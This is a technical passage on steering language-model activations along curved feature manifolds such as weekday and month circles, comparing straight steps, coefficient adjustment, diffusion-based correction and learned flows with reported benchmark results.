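Prompts that share a value don't all produce the same activation, so later layers already have to handle some scatter around the curve. If activations scatter by σ in some direction and steering moves them a distance d in that direction, their typical distance from the curve grows from σ to √(σ² + d²). It grows by 12% when d is half of σ, and by 41% when the two are equal. Half the scatter is a reasonable limit for d, though the cut-off is arbitrary.

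The scatter has to be measured in the direction of the miss. If the scatter is 0.1r in each of 1,000 dimensions, the total is about 3.2r. A miss of r is then ten times the scatter in its own direction, even though it is less than a third of the total.

The other test is whether the gap between the end of the straight step and the curve affects later layers. Researchers can run the model from the end of the step and from the nearest point on the curve, then compare the results. The step is close enough if these results differ much less than the results for neighbouring values, such as Tuesday and Wednesday. Even a large gap may meet this test on an activation plateau, where changing the activations has little effect on later layers.

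Passing both tests shows only that a straight step is about as good as a move along the curve. Both can still end at a point where a small disturbance has a large effect, because parts of the curve are sensitive in this way. Gupta and colleagues found this for the stretches between weekdays. For example, the straight step and the curved move halfway from Tuesday to Wednesday both end at a sensitive point.

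### Which moves pass on a circle

The straight line between two values an angle θ apart on an ideal circle is furthest from the circle at its midpoint, where the gap is r(1 − cos(θ/2)). The table compares this gap with a scatter of 0.1r, which is an assumption, and a scatter of 0.23r, which Gupta's team measured for weekdays in web text after removing the shift caused by the preceding words. They did not measure months.

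| Move | Angle | Largest miss | Miss ÷ assumed scatter (0.1r) | Miss ÷ measured scatter (0.23r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent months | 30° | 0.03r | 0.3 | – |
| Adjacent weekdays | 51.4° | 0.10r | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Monday to Wednesday | 102.9° | 0.38r | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Monday to Thursday | 154.3° | 0.78r | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Opposite months | 180° | 1.00r | 10 | – |

With the assumed scatter, only steps between adjacent months pass. With the measured scatter of 0.23r, steps between adjacent weekdays pass too, but not by much. If 0.23r is the total over both directions of the circle's plane, the scatter towards and away from the centre is about 0.16r, and the ratio of miss to scatter rises to 0.6. Real weekdays are also unevenly spaced, so the miss ranges from 0.07r for the narrowest gap to 0.13r for the widest. The step from Monday to Thursday fails under any of these figures, and would fail even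 with the scatter of 0.65r that Gupta's team found before removing the effect of context.

The smaller scatter is the fairer baseline. Context shifts all seven days together, so a steered activation should be compared with the circle as shifted by that activation's context.

The approximate error formulas for short steps turn the half-scatter limit into a maximum length:

longest straight step between two points on the curve ≈ 2√(σ/κ)

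longest step along the tangent ≈ √(σ/κ)

On a circle of radius r with a scatter of 0.1r, the two limits on step length are 0.63r and 0.32r. Adjacent months are 0.52r apart, which is within the first limit, while adjacent weekdays are 0.87r apart, which exceeds both. The limits scale with the square root of the radius, so a feature that bends four times as sharply allows steps half as long for the same scatter.

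### A known starting value and a full step

The misses in the table are for steps that stop halfway. A full step from one centroid to another ends exactly on the curve, however far apart the two values are. Even the step from January to July, the worst case at the midpoint, has no error at the end.

Real activations don't start exactly at a centroid, most often because context shifts the weekday circle. The shift doesn't rotate the circle, so the difference between the Monday and Tuesday centroids is about the same in every context. Adding that difference to a shifted Monday gives a Tuesday with the same shift, which preserves the activation's information about the preceding text.

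The main drawback is having to know the starting value. This is easy when the prompt states the day. Otherwise, a probe has to read the day from the activation first, and misreading it leads to adding the wrong vector.

The size of the step also has to be right. At a fraction t of a straight step of length s, the activation's distance from the centre is

√(r² − t(1 − t)s²)

In a step from January to July, stopping at 95% of the step leaves the activation 0.1r inside the circle, and going to 105% puts it 0.1r outside. Step length matters less between adjacent weekdays, where stopping at 90% leaves the activation only 0.03r inside the circle.

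The bell-curve experiment in *The Shape of Beliefs* shows how much the choice of endpoints can matter. Its straight push to a mean of 500 used half of the vector from the average for 300 to the average for 700, so it ended midway between those two averages. A straight push along the full vector from the average for 300 to the average for 500 would have ended at the average for 500. The spline did better partly because it used information about the values between 300 and 700.

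### A short range on a gentle curve

A curved feature can be nearly straight over the range someone uses. If the curvature is constant, a straight line from 300 to 400 on the bell-curve manifold would stray from the manifold about one-sixteenth as far as a line from 300 to 700.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, interpolating between the probes for means of 300 and 400 gave a working probe for 350 without retraining, which fits this picture. But a probe gives the direction that best distinguishes values, which can differ from the direction in which the activations move. A more direct check would measure how far the average activation for 350 lies from the straight line between the averages for 300 and 400, then compare that distance with the scatter.

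### Several short steps

A single straight step from Monday to Thursday leaves the curve by up to 0.78r. Going through the Tuesday and Wednesday centroids reduces this to 0.10r. Both routes end at Thursday, so the smaller steps help only if the intermediate points matter.

Recomputing the direction is more useful when the end point isn't known in advance. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a network that computes a step from the current activation and a description of the concept, then repeats the process from the new activation. They tested it on Gemma-2-2B-IT with concepts the network wasn't trained on. Their score, which has a maximum of 2, combines how well an answer includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

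| Number of steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

Most of the benefit came from the second step, and there was no significant gain after the third. This is some evidence for recomputing, but the three-step version also runs the same network three times instead of once, and the extra passes might have helped even on a straight feature. A one-step version with a network three times as deep would be a better comparison.

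### Goals that need only the end point

Someone who wants the model to say "Thursday" doesn't need it to pass through sensible outputs for Tuesday and Wednesday. There may also be little between the weekday values to preserve. Engels and colleagues at first described the days and months as clusters at the corners of a seven-sided and a twelve-sided figure, with nothing between neighbours, and Gupta's team later found little between the clusters.

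Following the curve helps more when the intermediate values are meaningful, as with ages or the mean of a distribution, and someone wants to stop at one of them. The layer also matters. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the weekday circle, the output changed in steps at layer 2 but more smoothly at layer 28. A late edit can therefore produce a gradual blend of two days, even though the model's earlier layers may not use such a blend.

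### What a correction can and cannot repair

If a straight step misses by too much, the obvious remedy is to move the activation back towards natural ones. On a circle, this corrects the radius but not the angle. In the earlier example with seven starting days, it would bring the very weak Monday that came from a Sunday to normal strength, but it would not fix the four activations that ended up on the wrong day.

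The methods below differ in how they define "natural" and in whether they use any information about where the activation should end up.

### Choosing the coefficient for each activation

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, keep the fixed vector and adjust only α. They collect prompts on which the model shows the target behaviour and prompts on which it doesn't, and use the last token's activations at each layer. The method then works as follows:

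1. Compute the difference of means, and keep only the principal components that explain 40% of the variance.
2. Fit a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ to the activations with the behaviour.
3. Find the distance from μ that 95% of these activations fall within.
4. For each new activation, choose the largest α that keeps the steered result within that distance.

The distance is the Mahalanobis distance,

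√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

which counts a given departure as larger in directions where natural activations vary less. The limit on α is a quadratic equation, so the method can solve it exactly at every token and layer. It steers only at layers where the vector separates the two sets of prompts well.

The team tested it on six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. A positive score is the share of answers lacking the behaviour that steering corrected, and a negative score is the share of good answers it spoiled. The table averages their results for longer answers over the six models:

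| Target behaviour | Score, adjusted α | Score, fixed α = 1 | Perplexity, adjusted α | Perplexity, fixed α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing details | 0.25 | 0.06 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Favouring short-term reward | 0.52 | 0.05 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Answering harmful requests | 0.86 | 0.84 | 5.8 | 5.1 |

The adjusted coefficient steered much better on two behaviours and about equally well on the third, but perplexity was slightly higher on all three. On seven classification and multiple-choice tasks, it averaged 0.38, compared with 0.15 for a fixed α of 1 and 0.20 for a fixed α of 1.5.

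Some of this gain probably comes from steering harder. In Gemma-2-2B, the adjusted coefficient averaged between 0.12 and 0.33 over layers and tokens, while the fixed one averaged 0.08, presumably because it acted on few layers. Vogels and colleagues tried only two fixed coefficients, so a better choice of strength and layers might have narrowed the gap. But raising the fixed coefficient to 1.5 lowered the average score on the longer answers from 0.32 to 0.27.

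Adjusting α to the input isn't enough by itself. The team also tested MERA, an earlier method that sets α from the activation's position along the steering vector but doesn't check whether the resulting activation is typical. MERA averaged a score of 0.18 and a perplexity of 7.7 on longer answers. Its one tunable setting came from a dataset of spam text messages, so that setting may have suited the other tasks badly.

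The method takes little compute once someone has labelled the prompts, but it models the typical region of natural activations crudely, as an ellipsoid around one average. If the target class were all seven weekdays, that average would be the centre of the circle. Within the plane of the circle, each day would have a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.41 and the centre a distance of 0, so the method would rate the empty centre as more typical than any real weekday. It also doesn't check the 60% of the variance that it discards. Because it picks the largest allowed α, it tends to leave activations at the edge of the typical region.

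Sometimes no α brings the activation into that region, and the method then stops where the line comes closest, which can leave the wrong value in place. On an ideal circle, with Tuesday as the target and the other six days as the contrast, the difference of means points from the centre towards Tuesday. A Wednesday activation moving in that direction gets no closer to the Tuesday centroid than 0.78r, which is outside the typical region if Tuesday activations scatter by only 0.23r. At its closest point it is 38° from Tuesday, so it would still be decoded as Wednesday. Only Friday and Saturday activations would end up as Tuesday.

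The limit may also weaken steering. When Vogels and colleagues let activations move slightly further from the target distribution, the steering score tended to rise a little.

### Returning activations with a generative model

An ellipsoid can't describe a ring or a set of separate clusters, but a generative model can. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on a billion activations from web text. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. In training, it sees mixtures

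z_t = (1 − t) × activation + t × noise

and learns to predict the direction from the activation to the noise, which it can then follow backwards. To correct a steered activation, the researchers mix it with an equal share of noise (t = 0.5) and let the model remove the noise in about 20 steps. Ideally the result is an activation that could have come from ordinary text and that still contains the concept. They call this "on-manifold" steering, in the sense that the activation is no longer rare. The method doesn't refer to the curve of any particular feature.

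The correction allowed stronger steering at the same fluency. When steering Llama 3.1 8B towards positive sentiment, an uncorrected vector 1.2 times as long as the average activation and a corrected one 1.6 times as long produced text with equal fluency scores. For an "evil" persona, the scores were equal at a coefficient of 2 without the correction and 3 with it, but both were only 34 out of 100, so neither vector produced fluent text. At equal fluency, the corrected vectors also produced more of the trait for all three personas tested.

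One pair of examples shows both the benefit and the risk of the correction. The prompt was "Also last year, the government announced plans", and the steering was meant to produce a positive continuation. With plain steering, the model wrote "to build a new 1,000,000," and kept adding zeros. With the correction, it described a new railway line 1,000 km long, which is fluent but not especially positive. The correction may have restored normal text by removing some of the steering.

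Adding more noise lets the diffusion model repair more of the damage, but it also hides more of the original activation. Passing even unsteered activations through the process raised Llama's average loss by 0.051, or about 5% in perplexity, and the instruction-tuned version's by 0.086. If a feature's values lie close together compared with the noise, the process could change one value into another.

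Luo and colleagues list other limits. The diffusion model processes one token at a time, with no information about the surrounding text or the intended concept, so it can return an activation that is typical of web text but wrong for the particular sentence. Most of the experiments corrected only one layer.

The method also requires a lot of computation. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one high-end graphics processor. The corrector for the 8-billion-parameter model has 3.4 billion parameters and runs about 20 times for each activation, so correcting every generated token would take roughly eight times as much computation as the language model itself. In tests on the 1-billion-parameter model, the correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation, so there is less reason to use it if a shorter vector produces the desired behaviour.

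*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the missing information about the goal with a generative model that takes a written condition such as "Be helpful". The model moves an activation partway back towards noise, conditioned on a description of the activation's current state, then forward again, conditioned on a description of the target. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how far back the activation moves, so a small value keeps the result close to the original.

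A single model, trained on activations from about 270,000 examples, handles many concepts. It had the highest persona scores in all three language models that Shi and colleagues tested, ahead of the difference of means. But the persona score averages only answers with a coherence rating above 40. A method that often produced nonsense could still score well on the answers that remain, so the ranking doesn't show whether the correction prevents incoherent text.

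### Learned flows

The network that Jin and colleagues trained uses a similar kind of mathematics for a different purpose. It starts from the unsteered activation h and follows a learned velocity v:

h_(k+1) = h_k + (T/N) × v(h_k, kT/N, c)

N is the number of steps, c is the written description of the concept, and T sets the overall strength. Here v depends on the concept, the current activation, the other tokens and the stage of the process. If it depended only on the concept, this would be ordinary additive steering with T as the coefficient.

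The gain over plain addition is large. On AxBench, a set of concepts described in words, the scores for concepts included in training were:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| HyperSteer, one learned vector | 0.74 | 1.09 |
| Learned flow, three steps | 1.03 | 1.19 |

Most of this improvement doesn't require a curved path. HyperSteer uses a trained network to compute a vector, then adds it in a single step. It achieves about two thirds of the flow's gain over the difference of means in the smaller model and almost nine tenths in the larger one. These shares are approximate because the results come from different papers, and the older methods tuned their strength for each concept while the flow used T = 2 throughout.

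Jin and colleagues found that the learned paths bend. In a version with ten steps, the early and later steps pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities below 0.25. Paths for different concepts started in a shared direction and then separated. They take this as a sign that effective steering needs curved interventions, but the next layer receives only the end of the path, and a single vector could reach the same point. The bend could simply reflect how this network splits the total change across its steps.

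The total push differed from token to token, which is a better argument against a fixed vector. The average cosine similarity between the pushes at two positions was only 0.29, whereas a fixed vector would give 1. Curved features could cause this variation, but so could the ordinary need to steer a noun differently from a comma.

The network is trained to make the desired text likely, with a penalty for pushing different concepts in the same direction, but nothing in the training keeps the activations close to natural ones. Good scores therefore don't show that the steered activations are typical or on any feature's curve. Fluent answers can also be factually wrong. Asked why stars are hard to see in cities, with numerical references as the target concept, the steered model claimed that 181,000 artificial lights illuminate the night sky. The scores measured whether the answer included the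 concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, with no separate score for accuracy.

The network slows text generation moderately, to 1.5 times as long in the smaller model and 1.4 times as long in the larger one. Training takes more work, since each language model needs its own network, and the smaller Gemma's network overtook prompting on new concepts only after training on somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. For a single behaviour with a known starting value, a full step between two averages takes far less computation.
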